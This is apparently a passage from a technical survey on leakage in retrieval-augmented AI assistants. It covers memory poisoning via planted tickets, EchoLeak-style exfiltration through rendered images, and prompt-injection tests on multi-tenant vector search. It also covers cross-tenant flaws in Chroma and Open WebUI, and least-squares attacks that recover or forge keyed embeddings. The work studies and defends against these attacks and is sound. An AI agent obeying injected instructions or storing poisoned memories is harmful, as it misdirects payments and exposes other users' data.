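Summaries create a further gap because when an agent reads the ticket and stores "refunds over £500 go to the account on the form", the agent becomes the new record's author. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that agents retrieve long-term memories without verifying where they came from. It measured an average success rate of 50.46% for memory poisoning across two agents. A summary would need to inherit the label of its least trusted source, and so would any later record based on it. These labels would also let an operator find the copies after deleting the original.

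The software has to enforce the label, because the model may ignore a label it is only shown. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped outside text in tags that marked it as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. For instructions about an agent's actions, this cut the storage rate from 91.5% to 2.0% with GPT-5.5, but only from 97.0% to 70.0% with GPT-5.4.

### Separating writers from readers

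Companies usually control who can read a document collection more carefully than who can add to it. Anyone can email an employee, for example, but perhaps only five people can change the refund policy. If an assistant searches emails and the policy together, outsiders gain some influence over its answers about refunds. Separate collections, each with its own list of who can add to it, would prevent this as long as the assistant doesn't mix them when answering a question that only one should inform.

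The idea is older than language models. In a 1977 report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba described a "low-water mark" rule, under which a program becomes only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy data it has read:

trust after reading = min(trust before reading, trust of the text)

The program may then change only data at or below that level. If outside mail has level 0, staff 1 and the finance team 2, the manager's assistant starts at 1 and drops to 0 when it reads the ticket. It could still draft a reply to the customer, but not pay a refund or store a memory that later sessions would treat as the manager's own preference.

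Under this rule, trust can fall but never rise. Most office work involves outside mail, so an assistant would soon lose the right to do much. Developers could reduce this problem by having one model read the ticket and pass only an order number to a second model, which handles the refund without ever seeing the ticket. The customer still chooses the number, but a fixed rule can compare it with the order records.

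A narrower rule, covering just memory, would let the assistant store a preference only if the user had stated it directly or confirmed it after seeing where it came from. Users would lose some convenience, because the assistant could no longer learn their habits from the documents they share without asking them to confirm. They also might not read the confirmations carefully.

### Informing an answer without authorising an action

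An assistant can use retrieved text in an answer without letting that text authorise a tool call. It could tell the manager that a ticket contains a request for payment to a different account. The payment would still have to pass the fixed checks on the manager's limit and the customer's card, so the planted ticket couldn't redirect the money through the assistant.

EchoLeak shows that restrictions on tool calls should also cover displaying an answer. Displaying Copilot's answer was enough to make the browser contact another server, without Copilot sending an email or calling an outside service. A system that forbids retrieved text from triggering tools but still loads images from any address can leak data this way. The simplest fix is for the system to load nothing from outside when it displays an answer, which removes one way of sending data out.

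The rule also has to cover what data each approved call may include. In the attack by Gao and colleagues, the user's request did require the tool, and the harm came from the records that the agent sent with the call. A weather service needs only a city and a date, so the software can refuse to send anything else. A free-text field, such as the notes on a medical appointment, is much harder to restrict.

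There is less evidence for these controls than for the attacks. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, and Pulipaka and colleagues tested only detectors and instructions to the model. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found a gap between the protections that researchers have proposed and those that are mature. Fixed rules about authors or recipients resist rewording by an attacker, but a developer can still write the wrong rule or forget to cover a channel.

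Restricting an assistant's tools does not stop it from giving a false answer. If the assistant tells the manager that large refunds now go to the account on the claim form, the manager may open the bank's website and make the transfer by hand. To prevent that, the assistant must answer policy questions only from records that the finance team controls, and show the manager which record it used.

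## Three tenants sharing one vector index

A filter on authorship controls which of a company's own records can inform an answer. When several companies share a vector store, each search also has to leave out every other company's records, however well they match the question. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the rule for a safe search like this:

results = {d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

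Here D is the set of stored documents, q the question, u the user and θ the threshold. P is the access policy, which depends on the user and the document but not on the question. A document has to meet both conditions, so no score can make up for a missing permission. Rewording the question can change only which of the permitted documents come back.

### A test with and without the permission check

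Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, built this rule into OGX, an open-source framework for running AI agents, and then tested it there, so they were evaluating their own system. They invented three tenants, called finance, engineering and legal, and gave each 100 documents on partly overlapping topics.

The loop that searches, calls tools and queries the model ran either in the client's program or on the server, with or without a permission check. In each of these four configurations, the researchers posed as a user of one tenant and asked 300 questions seeking another tenant's documents. They also sent 90 prompt injections, some of which told the system to ignore its instructions or claimed a different role. They counted a leak whenever the search returned at least one passage the user had no right to read.

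| Loop runs on | Permission check | Cross-tenant questions that leaked | Injections that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 80.0% |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 62.2% |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The rates near 100% come from users asking for other tenants' documents, so they don't show how often ordinary questions leak. Because those documents were usually the best matches available, a search that ranked by relevance alone was almost certain to return them. In a separate test with artificial embeddings that gave different tenants' documents a similarity of about 0.95, 52% of queries leaked without the check.

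The injections leaked less often than the plain questions, which suggests that the injected instructions didn't cause the leaks. Arceo and Narsing attribute them to ordinary retrieval by relevance. With the check in place, the injections had no effect on what the search returned, because the policy ignores the wording of the prompt. A correctly written check should produce zero leaks, since it makes a fixed comparison rather than an estimate. The test therefore mainly shows that the OGX code follows its design.

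The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the login service took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than 1. The model took three to seven seconds to reply.

In the test, a check in the client worked as well as one on the server, but only because nobody had modified the client. Someone who modifies it can skip the check and call an unprotected search directly. Running the whole loop on the server prevents this, though it added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load.

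Arceo and Narsing's guarantee of no leaks rests on four assumptions:

- The login service assigns every user to the right tenant.
- The server records each document's owner when it stores the document, and nobody can change that record.
- The model may reveal anything it reads, so the check has to come before the text reaches it.
- The vector store applies its filters correctly.

The test used a mock login service, so it didn't check the first assumption. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who control the server, insiders with access to the infrastructure, leaks through response times or caches, or facts that the model learned in training.

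### Separate stores, partitions and a shared index

A provider can keep its tenants' embeddings apart in three main ways:

| Layout | What separates the tenants | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A store for each tenant | Different databases and credentials | Rises with the number of tenants | Someone obtains or misconfigures the credentials |
| A partition for each tenant in one store | Each search covers one partition | Lower, but with many partitions to manage | A user names another tenant's partition |
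| One index with a tenant identifier on each record | A filter on every query | Lowest | One query lacks the filter |

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the MCP ecosystem, describes an attack on a store with none of these protections. One tenant writes a query whose embedding lies close to another tenant's data, and the search returns a private document. All three layouts stop this attack when they work, and they differ mainly in which failures would let it through.

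Separate stores are the hardest to get wrong, because a query without a filter still reaches only one tenant's data. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that also gives each department its own model instance. The design stopped 92% of 55 attacks on the infrastructure. The remaining risks came from misconfigured credentials and shared logs, which can hold the same text that the stores keep separate.

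Duplicating the model for each tenant is expensive. A provider with 50 tenants and two models would need 100 deployments, compared with two if the tenants share them. Arceo and Narsing argue that tenants can share a model safely as long as the server gives it only permitted text. A provider could therefore keep the stores separate, share the model, and avoid most of the extra cost.

A separate store for each tenant suits a provider with a few large customers whose contracts require strict isolation. A provider with thousands of small customers will probably prefer a shared index, in which case every query must include a tenant filter.

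### Filtering before or after the search

In the usual top-k search, the results depend on whether the software checks permission before or after it picks the best matches. Pre-filtering removes the records that the user may not see and then finds the best k of the rest. Post-filtering finds the best k in the whole index and then removes the forbidden ones, which may leave few results or none. The order would not affect the results if the search returned every document above a relevance threshold.

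Suppose a tenant owns 100 of the 50,000 passages in an index, and other tenants' passages match its questions equally well. A search that fetches 25 candidates will find, on average, 25 × 100 / 50,000 = 0.05 of the tenant's passages. About 19 searches in 20 will find none of them, even though one of them may contain the answer.

Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with sqlite-vec, a small vector store that can't apply the filter during the search. Their software fetched five times as many candidates as it needed and then dropped those belonging to other tenants. In the table, recall is the share of relevant passages that reached the final top five.

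| Passages in the index | Recall | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

Post-filtering stayed safe at every size because the software checked each passage before the model could read it. Recall fell because other tenants' passages filled the list of candidates. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, since a company's own documents often fit its questions better than other companies' documents do. Fetching more candidates also helps, but for a small tenant in a large index, the search might have to fetch nearly everything.

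The same effect casts doubt on another of the paper's results. Arceo and Narsing report that filtering passages raised precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. A separate index for each tenant scored only 0.200, although it found every relevant passage and ranked it first. These numbers make sense if each question had one relevant passage. A full list of five would then have a precision of 0.200, and a list that the filter had cut to two or three would score higher without being more useful.

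A short list of results can also reveal information about other tenants. If a user searches for news of a merger and gets one result instead of the usual ten, the user may guess that other tenants hold documents on the subject. Arceo and Narsing's leak rate wouldn't measure this, since it counts only the passages that a search returns.

### Putting the rule in the database

A shared index is safest when programmers don't have to remember the filter. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can attach the condition to a table through a feature called row-level security. An extension called pgvector lets PostgreSQL store and search embeddings, so the same condition can cover a similarity search. Kumar (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Permission*, gives a policy that amounts to this:

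a row is visible if its tenant = the session's tenant, and its allowed roles include one of the session's roles

The database adds the condition to every query that the assistant's account runs on the table, whoever wrote the query. If a program doesn't set the tenant, Kumar's version returns no rows instead of all of them. But the table's owner bypasses the policy unless an administrator forces it to apply, and accounts with full administrative rights always bypass it. Row-level security doesn't restrict an assistant that connects through an account that bypasses the policy.

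Row-level security also doesn't guarantee pre-filtering. pgvector's indexes save time by finding approximate nearest neighbours without comparing the query with every record. Kumar explains that, by default, pgvector collects one set of candidates from the index and then applies the policy. A search for ten passages can therefore return one or none, with no error message, and the team may blame the language model for the incomplete answer.

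pgvector 0.8.0 added an option to keep scanning until enough rows pass the policy or the scan reaches a limit, 20,000 records by default. For the tenant with 100 of 50,000 passages, 20,000 records would include about 40 of its own, which is plenty. If the index held 50 million passages instead, they would include 0.04 on average. Arceo and Narsing list pgvector among the stores that filter during the search and keep perfect recall at any size, but Kumar's account implies that pgvector's recall depends on how an operator configures it.

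In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) compared two ways of organising 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. One kept documents, embeddings and permissions in a single PostgreSQL table. The other stored embeddings and permissions separately and used application code to combine the results. Across 1,000 queries, the split system leaked in 0.2% of cases and the single table in none. A search limited to one tenant and one category took a median of 0.46 milliseconds with the single table and 1.77 with the split system.

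Budigi and Sirigiri got the 0.2% by simulating the split system inside PostgreSQL, along with bugs in its filter, so the figure depends on the bugs they chose and isn't a rate observed in real products. They used pgvector 0.6.0, which lacks the option to continue scanning, and reported speed but not recall, so some of the fast searches may have returned too few results.

They also say leaks from the single table are impossible, because the database applies the filter itself. But in their example query, a programmer has to write the tenant condition. If the programmer leaves it out, only a policy attached to the table would prevent a leak.

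The single table has a clearer advantage when permissions change. The database can update a document, its embedding and its permissions in one step. The split system needed two updates, which were 3.54 milliseconds apart on average, and a search between them could use outdated data. A gap that short rarely matters, but if the second update failed, a person might keep access to a document until someone noticed.

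### Where the tenant identifier comes from

The database compares each record's tenant with a value that another program supplies, so anyone who can set that value can read any tenant's records. The server should take the value from the authenticated session, which the user can't alter by typing. In OGX, for example, the login service confirms who the user is, and the server derives the user's attributes from that identity.

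The server should set the tenant for each search, and the search tool that a model calls should have no tenant field. The tenant shouldn't be taken from the text of the request, where anyone can write "I work for Beta", or from a language model, because a prompt injection can make it request a different tenant.

A classifier that guesses the tenant from the question would bring back the original problem. If an Alpha employee had asked Eric's refund question, a similarity-based classifier would have chosen Beta's records.

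Row-level security has the same weak point. Kumar warns that any session can change the setting that holds the tenant identifier. If the model can write its own database commands, it can switch to another tenant and search that tenant's rows while the policy is still enforced. Kumar recommends that the model call a fixed search function instead. Alternatively, the database can accept an identity only after verifying a signed session token.

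Some people, such as an accountant with two clients on the same platform, work for more than one tenant. The accountant's request may name the client, but the server has to confirm that the client is on the list attached to the accountant's session. The accountant can then use the request to choose among existing rights, but not to add one.

The identifier stored with each record needs the same protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54601* (2026) describes a flaw in FastGPT, a platform for building assistants on company documents. A tenant could save a record that carried the identifier of another tenant's dataset. Later permission checks relied on these mixed labels, so a tenant that knew the right identifiers could read, change or delete the other's data. This violates Arceo and Narsing's second assumption, and a filter that compared the labels perfectly wouldn't have fixed it.

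### One question, three paths

Suppose a hosting company runs assistants for the wholesaler, a law firm and a clinic, all on one index. A buyer at the wholesaler asks, "How much notice do we give to end a supply contract?" The system may look up data in three ways before the buyer has finished:

1. **Search.** The server adds the wholesaler's identifier, and the search returns the wholesaler's contract, record 8812. Without the identifier, the law firm's notes on supply contracts might rank higher and end up in the answer.
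2. **Cache.** A shared answer cache has to compare tenant identifiers too. Otherwise the buyer could receive an answer written for the law firm, however good the search filter is.
3. **Fetch by number.** The answer links to record 8812, and the buyer clicks on it. If the server checks only that the record exists, the buyer can change the number to 8813 and open a document from the clinic.

The third lookup involves no embeddings, so a team that thinks of leakage as a similarity problem may overlook it. Leaving the identifier out of any one lookup exposes the data even if the other two are correct.

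Researchers have found gaps of this kind in several products. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59098* (2026) reports that semantic search in LobeChat, a chat application, did not filter by user ID, so a logged-in attacker could retrieve the text of another person's file by supplying the file's ID. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-30859* (2026) reports that a database query tool in WeKnora, a document search framework, let any tenant read other tenants' private messages and access keys. The tables without tenant isolation included the one for embeddings.

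Open WebUI, another chat application, had five code paths that turned a reference to a file or document collection into text for the model. Three of them searched the vector store without any permission check, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44560* (2026). *Open WebUI Vulnerable to IDOR* (Orr, 2026) describes a related insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a flaw in which knowing an item's identifier is enough to get the item. The code that managed document collections correctly refused unauthorized users, but the retrieval code returned the same content to anyone who knew the collection's identifier.

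Open WebUI's developers added the missing checks in version 0.9.0, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-54019* (2026) reports a way around them. When Open WebUI ran with a shared Milvus vector store, it inserted a name supplied by the user into the filter, so a specially written name could change what the filter meant.

The clearest example of the third path is in Chroma, an open-source vector store that divides its data into collections, each owned by a tenant. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) explains that Chroma checks the tenant when a program requests a collection by name, but not by identifier. A comment in the code says the check is unnecessary because an identifier already picks out a single collection, which is true but doesn't establish that the requester may open it. Any logged-in user with the identifier can read, change or delete another tenant's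 data.

Chroma's identifiers are long and hard to guess, which makes an attack more difficult, but they tend to appear in links, logs and error messages, and a former employee may still have them. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found the same flaw in the Rust version of Chroma, whose server code runs in production. The company first reported its findings to Chroma's developers in February 2026 and had received no reply when it disclosed a first flaw in May. Its June advisories list the latest releases as affected.

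Chroma also has an older interface that operators can't switch off. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) shows that this interface sends the permission check an empty value instead of the tenant, so even a well-written check has no tenant to compare. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45831* (2026) reports that Chroma's simple role-based check tests whether a user has a permission, such as reading, but not which tenant the permission applies to.

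Row-level security would cover both search and fetch by number if they read the same protected table through a restricted account. It wouldn't cover a cache or a file store outside the database. An operator could test every path by giving each tenant a document with a unique phrase, then trying to reach it while logged in as a different tenant. Each new tool or interface may add another path that the test has to cover.

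### Cross-tenant incidents in real products

The best-documented incident involves Asana, which makes project-management software. On May 1, 2025, Asana released an MCP server that let AI assistants read customers' projects. On June 4 the company discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana notified potentially affected customers on June 16. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists tasks, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

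UpGuard found no indication that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana let customers request logs to check for themselves. Copies of its public status messages in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) show that Asana at first described the server as undergoing maintenance, on June 5, and mentioned a bug on June 16. The server was running again the next day.

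Vector search doesn't appear to have been involved, since UpGuard's account places the bug in the MCP server's code and doesn't mention embeddings. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls, which let users reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. That resembles the flaw in Chroma's role check, which tested what a user could do but not whose data it was.

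A more recent report, OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026), describes a researcher's claim to have reached other tenants' sessions in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, and run code in them. The page is weak evidence because it is a machine-written summary of a Reddit post from September. The claim concerns poor separation between sessions, again not vector search.

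Budigi and Sirigiri mention a production system that returned documents from another tenant's section of the store, but they name neither the company nor the product. Their anecdote is the closest thing to a real leak through vector search. The advisories on LobeChat, Open WebUI, WeKnora and Chroma show that such leaks were possible, but not that anyone lost data.

The lack of named victims is only modestly reassuring, because this kind of leak is hard to notice. Kumar points out that the search works as designed and triggers no alert. A buyer who reads that supply contracts need 90 days' notice has no reason to suspect the figure came from the law firm's files. To find such a leak afterwards, the operator would need logs of which documents each answer used and which tenant owned them.

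## Giving each organisation its own secret vector space

A tenant filter protects a shared index only on the code paths where a programmer applied it. Several research groups have proposed building the separation into the vectors as well. Each organisation gets a tenant secret, a cryptographic key that the software uses to transform every embedding before storing it and every query before searching. A query transformed with one organisation's secret should score close to zero against every other organisation's documents, even if someone forgot the filter.

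The simplest such transformation shuffles the order of the numbers. Suppose a question and a document both have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), so their similarity score is 1. The wholesaler's secret reverses the list and turns both into (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), so their score is still 1. The law firm's secret swaps the first two numbers, giving (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If the wholesaler asks the question and the law firm owns the document, the score is 0.

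A rotation has a similar effect but mixes all the numbers together. It preserves the angle between any two vectors rotated with the same secret, so searches within one organisation work as before. Vectors rotated with different secrets point in unrelated directions, so scores between them typically differ from zero by about 1/√d for embeddings of d numbers, or 0.036 for 768 numbers.

There is good evidence that the method keeps tenants' searches apart. In theory, it should also stop a cloud provider from working out the original embeddings if the provider stores only transformed vectors and never sees the secrets, but the evidence for this is poor.

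### How Trans-RAG transforms an embedding

*Trans-RAG* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for organisations that want to search one another's collections without trusting one another, such as hospitals in a joint study. The system computes the query's embedding once and transforms it separately for each organisation that the user may search. It then sends each transformed embedding to the matching organisation's store and merges the answers.

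Each organisation has a 256-bit key, which determines all the random-looking choices in the transformation. One stage works like this:

1. **Permutation.** Shuffle the order of the numbers.
2. **Noise.** Add a vector of length 0.1, whose direction depends on the key and on the embedding itself.
3. **Bounded nonlinearity.** Add a fixed offset, then replace each number x with tanh(0.1x)/0.1. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, so no result can go beyond −10 or 10.
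4. **Rotation.** Multiply the list by a secret matrix that preserves lengths and angles, then add another offset.
5. **Noise again.** Add a second noise vector and undo the shuffle.

Trans-RAG runs three such stages with different settings and scales the result to length one.

### Results with ten organisations

Liu and colleagues divided three public search collections among ten organisations and tested eight embedding models. The transformation raised the average angle between different organisations' vectors from 58.33 to 89.90 degrees. The share of pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1 rose from 14.22% to 99.81%. Random directions in 768 dimensions would do about as well, with about 99.7% of pairs below 0.1.

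Ranking quality for authorised searches fell by only 3.5%, from 0.455 to 0.439. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and scores are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

The researchers then transformed queries with one organisation's secret and sent them to another's store, for all 90 combinations. Ranking quality fell from 0.407 to 0.037, which they call statistically indistinguishable from random retrieval. But each organisation had 100,000 documents in this test, so random retrieval should almost never find a relevant one, and 0.037 seems high for chance unless the test counted many documents as relevant.

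The transformation added about 70 to 110 milliseconds to a query with common embedding sizes, and about six seconds with embeddings of 8,192 numbers. Liu and colleagues also tried homomorphic encryption, which computes scores without decrypting the numbers. It added about ten hours to a search of 10,000 documents.

### A marker that guarantees the order

Rotation makes a high similarity score between embeddings from different organisations unlikely but not impossible. A 2026 scheme by Thuillier and colleagues instead appends a marker to each embedding to identify its group, meaning the documents that share an access policy. For nine groups, the marker could be a list of nine numbers, with a number M in the group's position and 0 elsewhere. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) derives how large M has to be.

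Let c be the score that a query and a document would have without markers, which lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying two markers position by position and adding up the results gives M² for the same group and 0 for different groups. The embedding has length one, so the extended vector has a squared length of 1 + M². The scores are therefore:

same group: (c + M²) / (1 + M²)

different groups: c / (1 + M²)

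The lowest possible score within a group is (M² − 1) / (1 + M²), at c = −1, and the highest possible score between groups is 1 / (1 + M²), at c = 1. Every document in the user's own group therefore ranks above every other document if M² − 1 > 1, or M² > 2.

| M² | Worst score within a group | Best score between groups | Groups separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | No, they can tie |
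| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | Yes |

This is a worst-case calculation. If no two embeddings in the collection pointed in opposing directions, so that c never fell below 0, any M² above 1 would be enough.

The software adds the marker after the model has finished, whereas the model reads the "role: account owner" label as part of the text. The embedding's fixed length limits how much any wording can contribute to the score.

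A very large marker causes a different problem, because it divides every difference between scores by 1 + M². The published code, which is meant for a store that ranks by distance, sets M to one billion. When Nouyep and colleagues used that setting in a store that ranks by cosine, the differences became too small for the computer to represent. Isolation was still perfect, but the search found only 2% of the results it should have found.

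The guarantee also covers only the order of the results, so if a group has six documents and the search asks for ten, other groups' documents fill the last four places. With M² = 3, a threshold between 0.25 and 0.5 would remove them. Nouyep and colleagues had 400 documents in each group, so this problem couldn't occur in their test.

### Encryption that keeps distances in order

Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, approached the problem from cryptography. Their scheme multiplies each embedding by a secret factor s and adds a small amount of noise that depends on a key. If document a is closer to the query q than document b is, by more than a chosen margin β, it is still closer after encryption:

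|q − a| < |q − b| − β implies |q′ − a′| < |q′ − b′|

Here |q − a| is the distance between two embeddings, and q′, a′ and b′ are the encrypted versions. The rule holds because the noise has a maximum size. Encryption multiplies every distance by s, and the noise on the two vectors then changes the result by at most sβ/2. Two scaled distances that differ by more than sβ therefore stay in the same order.

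A larger β hides more but makes the search less accurate. Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove that the scheme prevents one form of membership inference. They also prove that it resists attacks based on how often values occur, but only for data that follow a normal distribution. Text embeddings tend to cluster by topic, so the second proof may not apply to them.

IronCore Labs' *How It Works* describes a product based on this scheme. Each tenant gets its own scaling factor, noise key and secret shuffle. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so in a store that ranks by cosine, the scaling factor makes no difference and the shuffle has to separate the tenants.

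In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) put three quarters of the allowed noise on the stored vectors and one quarter on the query. The rule still holds between a query and the documents but no longer among the documents, which makes the store harder to analyse. Their encryption lowered the score of a standard text-recovery attack from 83.0 to 12.4 out of 100. They didn't test an attacker who first learns the transformation from known examples.

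### One property achieved out of four

Nouyep and colleagues did test that attacker. They ran the public code for Trans-RAG, the marker scheme and IronCore's encryption, along with a combination of the first two, and checked four properties that people often treat as one:

- **Isolation:** a search returns only documents from the user's own group.
- **Confidentiality:** nobody without the secret can recover an original embedding from its transformed version.
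- **Forgery resistance:** nobody without the secret can construct a query that works in another group's space.
- **Membership hiding:** someone who sees the stored vectors can't tell which ones belong to the same group.

All the schemes provided isolation in the test, which used 3,600 medical documents in nine groups. Without protection, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of all results were forbidden. With any of the schemes, no query returned a forbidden document, and the searches found as many relevant documents as a search with a perfect pre-filter.

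None of the schemes provided the other three properties. The attacker in these tests had aligned pairs, each an original embedding and its transformed version. An attack counted as successful once it reproduced 80% of the correct top ten results. The ranges below cover three embedding models, whose embeddings contain 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers.

| Scheme | Pairs needed to recover embeddings | Pairs needed to forge queries | Match between clusters and true groups |
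|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |
| Marker | 200–300 | 200–300 | 1.00 |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500–1,200 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Trans-RAG with marker | 200–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |

The researchers mostly raised the number of pairs in steps of 100 or more, so small differences between these figures mean little. Combining two schemes gave no clear extra protection.

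The test in the last column used no pairs. An ordinary clustering program sorted the stored vectors into groups, and a score of 1 means that it reproduced the true groups exactly. On unprotected embeddings, it scored about 0.001, no better than chance. Nouyep and colleagues explain that text embeddings share a common average direction, and each secret turns it to a different direction. The transformation that separates the groups therefore also lets a clustering program find them.

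How much this matters depends on what the groups are. A cloud provider that bills each tenant for storage already knows which records belong to which tenant. But if one company uses the method to separate its internal projects, a new cluster could reveal a confidential merger to the provider.

### Learning the transformation from examples

An attacker with aligned pairs can copy the transformation without finding the key. Suppose a secret rotation acts on embeddings of two numbers, and the attacker knows that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and that (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). To transform (0.8, 0.6), the attacker writes it as 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1). A rotation preserves such sums, so the result is 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (−1, 0) = (−0.6, 0.8). The attacker can transform any other two-number embedding the same way, using only these two pairs.

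With longer embeddings and some noise, the attacker uses least squares, the method that fits a line to scattered points. If E holds the known embeddings, one per row, and V holds their transformed versions, the attacker looks for the matrix A that makes EA as close as possible to V:

A = E⁺V

Here E⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E, which standard software computes. Multiplying a new query by A produces a forged query. A matrix fitted in the opposite direction, from V to E, turns stored vectors back into approximate originals.

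In theory, exactly copying a rotation of 1,024-number embeddings takes about 1,024 pairs. Fewer were enough in practice because text embeddings don't use all directions equally. For the three models, 90% of the variation lay in 159, 182 and 291 directions, which helps explain why larger embeddings were hardly any harder to recover. Forging queries did get harder with size, except against the marker scheme. Nouyep and colleagues attribute the added difficulty to the stricter requirement that a forged query retrieve the target group's real vectors.

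Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, found much the same for a single secret rotation of 192-number vectors. The attacker picked the right document out of 10,000 in 72% of cases with 50 pairs, and every time with 100. With 192 pairs, the attacker recovered the rotation almost exactly. In another test, the attacker also had a collection that contained the stored paragraphs among 100,000 others, and identified the exact paragraph 99.8% of the time with 100 pairs.

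### Where Trans-RAG's argument gives way

Liu and colleagues argue that recovering an embedding without the key is computationally infeasible, because an attacker would have to work out the permutations, rotations and noise all at once. They add that any efficient way of doing so would contradict the standard cryptographic assumption that values derived from a secret key look random to anyone without it.

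This argument relies on unknowns that the attacker doesn't need to find, such as which of the astronomically many ways to shuffle 768 numbers was used. A shuffle followed by a rotation preserves lengths and angles just as a single rotation does, and so do three such stages in a row. Without the noise and the nonlinearity, the whole transformation would be one matrix plus a fixed offset, and the attacker could estimate the matrix by least squares without recovering the individual shuffles and rotations.

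The nonlinearity is meant to prevent this, but at a strength of 0.1 it has almost no effect. It turns 1 into 0.9967, a change of about 0.3%, and changes numbers closer to zero even less. A typical number in a 768-number embedding is around 0.036 and changes by less than 0.001%. The proof relies on tanh flattening out and destroying information, but the curve is nearly straight in this range. Only offsets much larger than the embedding could push the numbers into the flat part.

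That leaves the noise. The attacker can't predict it, but it has to be small or the search would stop working. The six noise vectors in three stages add up to roughly a quarter of the embedding's length, and least squares averages them out over hundreds of pairs. The noise still limits how accurate the copy can be. Recovered embeddings reproduced at most 86% to 93% of the correct results for Trans-RAG, compared with 100% for the marker scheme.

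The cryptographic assumption doesn't establish security either. Least squares would work just as well if the rotations and noise were truly random instead of derived from a key, as long as every document went through the same rotations. A successful attack therefore doesn't distinguish key-derived values from random ones, so it doesn't contradict the assumption.

Liu and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who sees only transformed vectors and has no pairs. The results of Nouyep and colleagues don't refute the claim for that attacker, but the proof doesn't establish it either. Liu and colleagues tested searching with the wrong secret, but they didn't test reconstruction.

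### Whether the attacker needs an accomplice

A defender of these schemes could argue that aligned pairs are hard to get, which is a good argument when the attacker is a curious tenant on the same platform. Nouyep and colleagues assume that users can obtain pairs for their own group through the normal interface but need the storage provider's help to get another group's. They describe their results as a test of the protection that remains once an attacker has pairs, and they don't claim that pairs are always available.

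It is much weaker against the storage provider, which already holds the transformed vectors. The provider needs only the text of a few hundred stored passages, because anyone can run a public embedding model on a known text. Companies store plenty of text that outsiders can read, such as product manuals, regulations and press releases. A dishonest provider could also email texts to the company and watch which new vectors appear. It would have to guess how the software splits documents into passages, but no key protects that information. A thief with a copy of the store and some known documents could try the same attack.

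Attackers need even less help from the provider to break the marker scheme. All groups share one rotation, so attackers can learn it from their own group's pairs. They then need only one pair from the target group to find its marker.

An attacker may not need any pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced a method that translates text embeddings from one model's space to another's without any text in common. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, developed a version that needs less computation. It sorts each set of embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters between the sets by comparing how similar each is to the others in its own set. It then fits a rotation to the matches and refines it repeatedly. With about 26,000 sentence embeddings from each model, this took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. For each pair of models, it ranked the correct match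 first for 96% to 100% of the test sentences. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also reports that Dar's method aligned every pair of text models tested almost perfectly.

These experiments matched the vector spaces of different models, not spaces separated by tenant secrets. A secret rotation should be easier to match in one respect, because it preserves similarities exactly, while two models agree on them only roughly. The added noise would make matching harder. The attacker would also need text with a similar mix of topics, and in Dar's tests both sets of text came from the same collection of questions. Neither Kurilenko nor Nouyep and colleagues tried this attack on a keyed store, so it is a plausible threat that still needs testing.

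### Signed queries, new keys and stronger encryption

Nouyep and colleagues suggest that a trusted server authenticate each transformed query, so that the store can reject any query that didn't come from the server. Someone with a copy of the store could still recover the embeddings.

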